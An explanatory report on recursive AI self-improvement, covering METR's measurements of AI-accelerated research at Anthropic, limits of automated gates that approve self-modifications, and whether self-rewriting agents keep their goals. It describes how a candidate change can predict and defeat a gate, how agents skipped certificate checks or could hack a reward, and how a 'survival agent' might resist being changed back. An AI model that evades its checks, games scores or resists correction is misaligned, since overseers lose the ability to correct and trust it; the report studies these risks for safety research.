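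OpenAI's figures are closer to a test of ability. Its models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. According to Naam, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was close to the average. On METR's coding benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. Naam extrapolates the benchmark trend to about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, two later OpenAI models. Even the 4-hour figure is about 16 times the task length OpenAI saw on real research.

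He acknowledges that the tasks differ. The flat trend may also be misleading because researchers probably hand over harder, messier work as models improve, so a model could get better without its success rate changing. Still, the gap is a good reason not to read benchmark results as forecasts of autonomous research.

Estimates based on the amount of code written are higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, estimated what that implies for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and found that coding agents alone raised total output by more than a factor of two in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. His assumption about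 the code is the weak point, because a coding agent can produce a thousand lines where a person would have written two hundred.

The highest figures come from staff estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

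A twelvefold gain in someone's work could also be real but barely speed up the company. Suppose that a researcher spends half her time on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. She would get through about 1.85 times as much as before. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, she would only get through twice as much. This is a small example of the necessity argument, because any further gain has to come from the half that AI hasn't sped up, and part of that half is human judgement.

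### METR's study of Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure the effect on a whole company. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and spending on AI agents, and internal analyses of the speed-up. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

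Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched. Anyone who tracked only public releases would have seen less acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

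If Anthropic improves at twice its former pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without that extra help it would still improve at about 1.2 times its former pace. The former pace took Claude from a text chatbot to an agent that could work on software for hours. The 80% estimate is therefore evidence that AI now makes progress much faster, but little evidence that progress would stop without it. The calculation assumes that other researchers' efforts would be as productive as before, and ignores the modest help that AI gave during the earlier period.

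The public has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence, and METR itself wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

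METR also listed reasons it might be wrong. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it could overstate improvement on other tasks. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates had recently risen again, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

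Anthropic's account moved towards METR's over the autumn. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

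METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic attached a threshold to a quantity that nobody can measure to within a factor of two.

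Shortly before METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1 to warn investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic had not identified any current model as having done so. It also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise a significant acceleration and might miss one again. This admission is perhaps more worrying than the warning, because a company that relies on slowing down at the right moment must be able to recognise that moment.

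### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Any large one-off increase in research effort, whether from hiring or from coding agents, produces a burst of progress, so a doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. The burst fades as the work gets harder, unless effort keeps rising. To distinguish a burst from a self-sustaining loop, researchers would have to check whether each of several generations of models brought a further acceleration, and one year at Anthropic is too short for that.

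Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the available data. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection extends a rise that began only in February 2026, and the last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest. But recent cautious forecasts have also done poorly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

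Naam estimates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He sorts self-improvement into five types. The first is AI that makes human researchers more productive, and the next three involve increasing autonomy with diminishing returns. Only the fifth, which needs accelerating returns, is a runaway. He sees real progress on the first two types, such as powerful models that train smaller ones, but no clear evidence yet of the third. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually but doubts it would become a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

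If Naam's loop strength is the same as r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. But the two quantities may differ, because r in the model describes research that AI has taken over completely. A loop in which people still do part of the work will be weaker, whatever the returns to research are.

Much of the disagreement is about diminishing returns. Naam expects them to slow the loop of AI improving AI. METR saw no strong sign of them at Anthropic, and no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and said it was not confident. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't compare it with Naam's figures.

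### Research without a self-modifying agent

The necessity argument usually involves an agent that rewrites itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejected that picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing an architecture, preparing data, running a test and comparing results. A company can automate each task with a service that does it and then stops. Together, the services improve AI technology, including themselves. This improvement is recursive, but no single agent has to modify itself or have a goal that outlasts its task.

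If Drexler is right, rapid growth may require AI to improve AI without requiring any system to rewrite itself, which is the kind of self-modification that frightens people most. Banning systems that rewrite themselves would then reduce capability only slightly, but it would also leave much of the danger in place, because AI services could still build a successor that nobody has examined properly.

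Drexler's scheme allows for human approval but does not guarantee it. People can inspect each service before putting it to use, and because each has a limited task, they know what to test. Drexler argued that oversight need not slow research much, since people could focus on systems that act in the world and let work on the underlying algorithms run quickly. That division seems harder to maintain now than in 2019, because companies use the same general models as research assistants and as products, and agents under test have reached systems outside their laboratories. A research system can therefore act in the world before anybody approves it for release.

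Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, draws a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, metalsmiths used iron tools to produce more iron, and railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which Ball believes no technology has ever done. He accepts that METR found good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion there, because he suspects that people specified most of the tasks Claude helped with.

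METR's findings mostly support his view. Employees told METR staff that AI sped up research mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish said in summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Ball also argues that METR ruled out only one kind of compute. Companies have greatly increased the compute they use to run models rather than train them, and running models is how an AI does research. This is consistent with METR attributing the speed-up to AI, since a laboratory that runs ten times as many agents is using more AI. But the speed-up may depend on spending that can't grow at the same rate indefinitely, as the model with limited compute would also predict.

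Based on this distinction, he supports laws to prevent people from handing AI control of its successors with little practical human oversight, but he would not ban the use of AI as an input to better AI. He argues that such a ban would sacrifice gains in medicine and security, and would deprive safety researchers of the AI systems they use to monitor agents and study how models work. He favours embedded outside evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents.

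Weak recursion keeps human approval by definition, because people still decide what to build and when to train it, while strong recursion removes that approval. A company can move from weak to strong recursion without deciding to at any one point. A manager may begin by choosing the experiments, later choose from a list that Claude has written, and finally approve whatever is at the top of the list. Ball asks for control "in actual fact", which is the right test, but the measures available in 2026 don't record it. Anthropic's index can show that Claude led a quarter of the work under supervision, but not whether the supervisors understood that work well enough to reject any of it.

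Rodriguez observes that when each model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check it before it starts helping build the next one. That can happen in a purely weak loop, with people formally in charge throughout. Anthropic told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It also said it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

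## Can an automated check tell which changes are safe?

When an AI changes itself faster than people can read the changes, a program might check them instead. In the earlier example, an automatic gate could handle the 950 changes a day that reviewers had no time to read if it were both sound, meaning it never accepted a change it should reject, and complete, meaning it never rejected a change it should accept. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither gate would be useful.

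No program can approve every safe change and reject every unsafe one. But the proof relies on conditions that developers can often avoid.

### The gate that demands a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own initial code and its utility function, which is the quantity it tries to maximise. While its ordinary program runs, a second process searches for a proof that switching to some new program would bring higher expected utility than continuing as before. The comparison accounts for what further searching might find, because a small improvement now might rule out a larger one later. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof.

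If this gate's axioms are true, every rewrite it accepts raises expected utility. But suppose a delivery robot's axioms include the claim that a bridge can carry two tonnes, when it can carry only one. The robot may correctly prove that a route over the bridge is best, and the bridge can still collapse under it. The proof also shows only that a rewrite serves the utility function as written, which may differ from what the designers wanted.

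The gate isn't complete, so it can't approve every improvement. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that the machine therefore misses infinitely many improvements. In their simplest setting, a program succeeds if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. It fails otherwise, including when it runs forever. To prove that a new program is an improvement, the machine has to prove that the old one fails, which may mean proving that it never stops.

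A computer could list every change that such a gate would accept by working through all possible proofs in order. No computer can list every improvement, because it would have to identify all the programs that never succeed. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could complete the computer's list by adding them.

Missing infinitely many improvements might not matter much, since infinitely many could remain. The greater difficulty is practical. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, which Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, attribute to how hard it is to obtain a suitable model of a complex learning system and a proof about changes to it. To prove that new weights will make a chatbot more helpful, the machine would need axioms about the people who will use the chatbot and what they will ask. Those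 axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone isn't the obstacle. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for such a machine to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

Developers of working systems have therefore given up the proofs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in their review of self-improving AI, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that even systems named after the Gödel machine rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

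### A candidate that defeats every gate

A gate that doesn't insist on proofs might seem able to do better. Moser and colleagues show that no program can be sound and complete for all changes, whatever method it uses. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a gate always reaches a decision and is both sound and complete.
2. Let the current program be one that fails because it outputs 0.
3. Write a candidate replacement that can run the gate and has access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists.
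4. When the candidate runs, it uses the gate to find out whether the gate would accept it. If the answer is yes, the candidate outputs 0. If the answer is no, it outputs 1.
5. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate fails just as the current program does, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement and is not sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate succeeds, so the gate has rejected an improvement and is not complete.

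Both decisions are wrong, so the gate in step 1 can't exist. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others.

This candidate is contrived, but real systems could acquire a weaker form of its ability to predict the gate's decision and act on that prediction. An agent can learn what the gate tends to accept by seeing which of its proposals succeed or by reading a reviewer's comments. The theorem proves only that for every gate, at least one candidate defeats it, so it doesn't show how often this would lead to bad changes.

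For a gate that judges one candidate at a time, the result nearly restates Rice's theorem from 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Such properties include being better than the current program and many that matter for safety, such as never sending a password to a stranger.

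Moser and colleagues go beyond Rice's theorem by showing that searching for an improvement runs into the same difficulty. A search program only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one, without judging every candidate, and it may read the code that produces the list. But for any such program, someone can write a list on which it fails whatever it does. The first candidate is an improvement unless the search program picks it, and the rest are copies of the current program.

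Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any candidate. An ordinary program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips and adopt the majority decision. That program would be sound and complete without randomness, which is impossible.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes an attack harder, because a proposer that can't see the code can't deliberately build the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, so the gate can't judge every possible change correctly. The secrecy also weakens as the proposer sees more of the gate's decisions. A gate that changes its behaviour over time has the same problem, because each state it can be in has its own defeating candidate.

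### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from similar mathematics. They started from the halting problem, for which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any program would harm people. Someone could give it a program that first runs another program in isolation and then does something harmful. The combined program does harm only if the inner program finishes, so predicting the harm would mean solving the halting problem for the inner program. That is impossible in general, so no such checker exists.

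The conclusion depends heavily on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their controller must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to run otherwise, so it has to be both sound and complete. A cautious controller could block any program with a harmful second step, without working out whether the program would ever reach that step. It would sometimes block a program that would never have reached it, but most people would gladly accept that.

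"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" accepts that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. It rejects the method for superintelligence, arguing that a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input. The paper's theorem doesn't establish that a helpful machine needs to be this general. For example, a system could propose vaccine candidates for an hour and then stop, and its operators could check that limit. The paper makes a stronger practical point, which is that even if a time limit makes a program's behavior predictable in principle, nobody can simulate the world well enough to predict all its effects.

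### What a time limit restores

The impossibility theorems concern programs that may run forever, but real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be fully reliable if people accept a narrower definition of improvement, in which the score counts only whether a program succeeds within a fixed number of steps. The gate also checks only a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit.

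It then runs the current program and each candidate up to the time limit, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. This procedure always finishes, returns only candidates that improve the timed score, and finds one if the list contains any.

The candidate that defeated every other gate fails here because it can't run the gate in time. The gate may run each candidate for the full time limit, so running the gate takes longer than the limit. The candidate runs out of time and scores zero. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

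The guarantee covers only the timed score, which is a measurable proxy for what the designers want. If a gate tests a coding agent for ten minutes, the theorem doesn't rule out a fault that appears on the second day. Tests that involve an environment must meet further conditions, including a finite set of possible actions and observations and exact probabilities for what follows each action. A chess program could meet these conditions, but an agent that deals with customers could not.

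### How correct decisions can add up to a loss

Even a gate that is never wrong about its proxy score can let a system get steadily worse. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which this happens. In a version with four tasks, the proxy score is the number of tasks the system solves within the time limit, and the true score is the number it eventually solves.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Proxy score | True score |
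|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct but slow | Correct but slow | Correct but slow | Correct but slow | 0 | 4 |
| After the first change | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Correct but slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After the second change | Correct and fast | Correct and fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

The gate accepts both changes because each raises the proxy score. Each change makes the system fast at one task but unable to solve another, and the proxy score doesn't register the loss because the system was already too slow on that other task to score any points for it. With 100 tasks, 50 such changes would raise the proxy score from 0 to 50 and lower the true score from 100 to 50.

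This is drift, a gradual movement away from the intended goal over many accepted changes. It can happen without any candidate predicting the gate and without any attempt to cheat. A help desk that counts only the calls resolved within five minutes could drift in the same way if its staff hurried through easy calls and hung up on people with hard ones.

A test with a longer time limit would have shown the true score fall from 4 to 3 after the first change. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using short tests for everyday decisions and occasionally running a longer one. If the longer test shows a loss, developers can return to an earlier version if they kept one. It is an open question how much damage a system could do between long tests if it learned when they took place.

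The example shows that drift can happen, but not that it usually does. In ordinary development, a change that makes one task faster often makes others faster too. The risk is greatest for qualities that the everyday test doesn't measure. For example, the hyperagents kept skipping certificate checks because doing so didn't lower their scores.

### Must a statistical gate run out of improvements?

In practice, most gates are classifiers, which use evidence about a change to estimate whether it is acceptable. Because the evidence is imperfect, they sometimes accept bad changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that if a classifier goes on accepting good changes indefinitely, the total number of bad changes it accepts will grow without limit.

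The argument uses two rates, both of which can vary from step to step. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change. The true positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the false acceptance rates to add up to a finite total however long the system runs, and the true positive rates to add up to infinity.

To meet the first condition, the gate has to become stricter over time. But a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes, because

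TPR ≤ C × δ^β,

where C and β depend on how similar safe and unsafe changes look to the gate, and β lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that a gate gives each change a score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. C is then about 2.72 and β can be 2/3. If the gate accepts one unsafe change in a thousand, it can accept at most 2.7% of safe ones. At one in a million, it can accept at most 0.027%.

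If δ shrinks as 1/n² at step n, the bound on TPR shrinks as 1/n^(4/3). Those bounds add up to less than ten, so the gate would accept fewer than ten safe changes on average even if the system ran forever. The same reasoning works whenever δ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some fixed p greater than 1. It doesn't cover some slower schedules in which the δ values still have a finite sum.

For those cases, Scrivens also calculates a limit for a fixed number of steps. If the false acceptance rates over a million steps can total 1, the rate at each step can be one in a million. The best classifier for the two bell curves would then accept about 87 safe changes over the million steps, while a "verifier" would accept about 500,000. The verifier's figure corresponds to accepting half of all safe changes, though the verifiers Scrivens tested accepted 29% and 35%. Both totals assume that every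 step offers a safe change, and they include changes that don't improve the system.

The size of the gap depends mostly on the distance between the two curves. Scrivens's formula gives these totals for other distances:

| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Safe changes the best classifier accepts in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | About 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | About 2,900 |
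| 3 | About 40,000 |
| 5 | About 600,000 |

Scrivens reports distances between 0.06 and 0.09 in three physical systems, where a classifier would do even worse than the headline figure. At a distance of 5, the classifier would accept more changes than the verifier. Developers can increase the distance by testing more if safe and unsafe changes look alike because each test is noisy. For example, averaging 25 independent tests raises a distance of 1 to 5. Repeating the tests does not increase the distance if none of them measures the relevant quality.

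The verifier accepts only changes within a region it can prove safe. Suppose a controller keeps a robot at least 20 centimetres from every obstacle on a list of routes, and changing the controller's settings by one unit can shift the robot's path by at most 40 centimetres. Any change of less than half a unit is then safe on those routes, but the proof doesn't cover other routes.

Scrivens's main assumption is that any group of changes containing safe ones also contains unsafe ones. The verifier's region contains only safe changes, so the assumption fails for a gate that can measure how far a change is from the verified version. A classifier that used this distance could accept exactly the same changes as the verifier. The theorem is therefore about gates with too little information, and the contrast between classification and verification is less fundamental than the paper suggests.

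Small safe regions also limit progress. Under the bounds Scrivens derives for language models, about 3.5 training steps fit inside the region for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and about 2.3 for a model with seven billion weights. The system can't move beyond the region, however many changes the verifier accepts, until someone verifies a new starting point. That requires the demanding test the gate was meant to avoid.

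The main experiment with GPT-2 provides little reassurance. Scrivens counted a change as safe if it didn't double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. That definition has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. All 50 changes tested inside the region met it, but Scrivens had capped the region's radius at 2.53 when the formula gives about 97, so the trials barely tested the formula.

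Scrivens also accepts that the theorem may not apply to changes from a discrete set. Edits to code and prompts are discrete, and they account for most of the gains in the experiments with self-modifying agents. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the more extensive experiments are in a companion paper on the open repository Zenodo. The trade-off between strictness and missed improvements is well established in statistics, but the comparison of 87 with 500,000 depends on too many choices to be used as a forecast.

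### Gates that tolerate some mistakes

A gate can also allow a limited risk of error. In Wu and colleagues' design, people set a limit, such as 5%, on the total risk of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The gate assigns half of this risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. Each candidate has to beat the current version on fresh evidence, and the system can't edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much risk remains.

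They tried this on 2,000 simulated runs of a program that tuned a numerical method. With a quick test alone, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the full gate, none did, and the final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that tested each change separately at the 5% level also made no mistakes and needed fewer evaluations than the full gate, so the shared budget brought no benefit in these runs.

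Wu and colleagues also find a limit like Scrivens's, but under a narrower condition. If the strength of the evidence for any one change has a fixed ceiling, a gate with a fixed lifetime budget will accept only a finite number of changes. A developer who can gather stronger evidence as the budget shrinks may escape this limit.

In November 2026, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a less strict alternative called TRUST. It limits the proportion of accepted changes that are harmful, where the earlier design limits the chance of accepting even one. Agents proposed changes to their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds. The researchers used three benchmarks, covering question answering and coding, and two language models. They compared TRUST with a gate that accepts any higher score, with two versions of Wu and colleagues'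 gate, and with PACE, which limits the risk of a mistake in each round separately. These are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model:

| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Genuine improvements accepted | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
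| Wu and colleagues, less strict version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, stricter version | No changes accepted | 0% | 0 |

TRUST rejected about six in every seven genuine improvements, yet the agents improved slightly more with it than with the gate that accepted half of the genuine improvements. That gate also accepted many harmful changes, which cancelled out some of the early gains. The difference in final gains is small, but it shows that a gate can reject most genuine improvements without slowing a system down. The strictest gate did stop improvement altogether, so how much a restriction slows improvement depends greatly on how much evidence it requires.

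TRUST performed much better than its guarantee requires. With the settings in these tests, the guarantee would have allowed an average of 30% of the accepted changes to lower performance by 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same test questions, and Gao and colleagues don't know how to calculate its correct size from the data. A gate that tolerates small losses can also let them accumulate, which statisticians who study updates to medical software call "bio-creep".

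All these experiments measured performance on a task. A safety gate would need a separate test for each kind of harm, and rare harms require many trials. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the system then changes again, the tester may have to repeat them all.

### What the theorems leave open

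The impossibility theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible change, but useful gates may still be possible for the changes a particular system is likely to propose. Developers also have several ways to avoid the worst case.

One way to make changes easier to check is to restrict the language in which a system can write them. A program can easily check that a new thermostat setting lies between 5 and 30 degrees, but it can't check everything that arbitrary new code might do. The structured trading rules in SHARP are an intermediate case, since they limit what the agent can express but still let it learn. But the restriction also rules out any improvement that the permitted language can't describe. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have built its better editing tool by adjusting a few settings.

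Developers can also use a one-sided gate, which accepts a change only if there is strong evidence that it is safe and rejects or sets aside everything else. The evidence might be a formal proof that the change doesn't touch the password file, even if nobody could prove that the change was an improvement overall. If the gate could safely approve 300 of the 950 unread changes, the system could adopt up to 350 a day instead of the 50 that people can review. The gate would leave the other 650 unapproved, but if the changes were equally valuable, the system would still improve up to seven times as fast as with human review alone.

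Larger periodic tests can catch some of what the everyday gate misses. They work best if the system can't predict their timing or content, and if developers stop building on recent changes until the results arrive. Moser and colleagues also leave open how much protection developers would gain by giving the gate more computing power than the proposer, or by keeping the proposer from learning about the gate's decisions.

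The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. Human review takes time, and a tired reviewer can miss a fault that a simple test would catch. But a reviewer can also notice that the test has stopped measuring what people want. In the example with four tasks, neither change failed the automatic gate's test, but a person who asked why the system could no longer solve the fourth task would have found the problem after the first change.

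## Would a system that rewrites itself keep its goals and accept limits?

People would not have to check every change if the system rejected changes to its goals and let its developers fix anything that still went wrong. The second premise of the dilemma would then be false.

Most of the theory concerns idealised agents that always choose the action that best serves a goal. Words such as "want" and "refuse" are shorthand for how such an agent acts, and the arguments don't depend on whether it has anything like feelings.

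### Reasons to improve and reasons to stay the same

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them. Omohundro (2009) illustrated the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

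The robot has a reason to improve itself because a better algorithm helps in every later game. Suppose it wins 50 games a day and could spend one day making a change that raises this to 60. It would give up 50 wins that day but gain 10 on each day after, so it would break even five days later and be ahead from then on. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a similar reason.

The same permanence makes a bad change very harmful. If an edit accidentally turned the robot into a checkers player, it would never win another chess game, so a robot that judges this future by its present goal will reject the edit. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to write their goals down explicitly, because later versions will make changes too and will need a record of what to preserve.

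He allowed three exceptions. A system might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as keeping that function's value at zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space. Or it might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

The wording of the goal also matters. A robot whose goal is a high number in its win counter can simply raise the number, which would not help if its goal were to win chess games.

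### An offer to make every outcome score 1

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It then discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

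Each agent compares the total reward it expects if it accepts the change with the total if it refuses. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward k moves ahead by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on every move adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10.

Suppose that the agent averages 0.6 per move if it keeps playing properly, which is worth 6. If it accepts the change, it will have no reason to play well, because every move will score 1 on the new function. Suppose that its average on the old function then falls to 0.1, which is worth 1. Counting from the first move after the change, the three agents reach different decisions:

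| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Way of playing it expects | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 10 | 6 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one that follows from the change | 1 | 6 | Refuses |

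The hedonistic agent accepts the change because it cares about how satisfied it will be later, by whatever standard it has then. After that, it may care only about stopping anyone from changing it back. Everitt and colleagues call the worst case a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent doesn't realize that editing itself can change how it plays. It expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it may accept the change by accident. It could damage its own circuits in the same way.

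The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, and it judges that future by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. It can still accept harmless changes, such as an edit that speeds up its calculations. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. It would be difficult to write one that penalised only harmful changes.

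The proof covers changes to the agent, but not cheating by changing something outside it. A realistic agent might hack the chess program to report a win after every move. Its utility function would be unchanged, but it would not be playing the chess its designers wanted. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect its later behaviour.

### Trusting a successor

That assumption is hard to satisfy, because an agent can't predict every action of a successor that is better than itself. If it could, it could already choose those actions. The agent needs general reasons to trust the successor's reasoning, much as a person can expect a chess engine to win without predicting its moves. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

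One apparently good reason for trust would be that the successor reasons by the same rules. Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, using a proof system T that is strong enough for arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove the following in T, for every action:

"If T proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe."

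This seems undeniable to anyone who trusts T, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, prevents the agent from proving it. The theorem states that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. The difficulty follows in four steps:

1. Choose any action, such as deleting every backup, and let P be the statement that deleting every backup is safe.
2. To trust the successor, the agent must prove in T that if T proves P, then P is true.
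3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, so T proves that deleting every backup is safe.
4. The same steps work for any other action, so T would prove that everything is safe, and its proofs would be worthless as a safety check.

If T is reliable, the agent therefore can't prove the general statement it needs. Its successor may be trustworthy, but the agent can't prove this with the proof system they share. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle.

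The agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor with a weaker proof system. For example, an agent that uses T plus an axiom that T is reliable could approve a successor that uses only T. But the successor would face the same problem, so its own successor would have to be weaker still. An agent that started with ten such axioms, each stating that the system before it is reliable, could approve ten generations, but each could prove less than the last, which makes this a poor basis for unlimited self-improvement.

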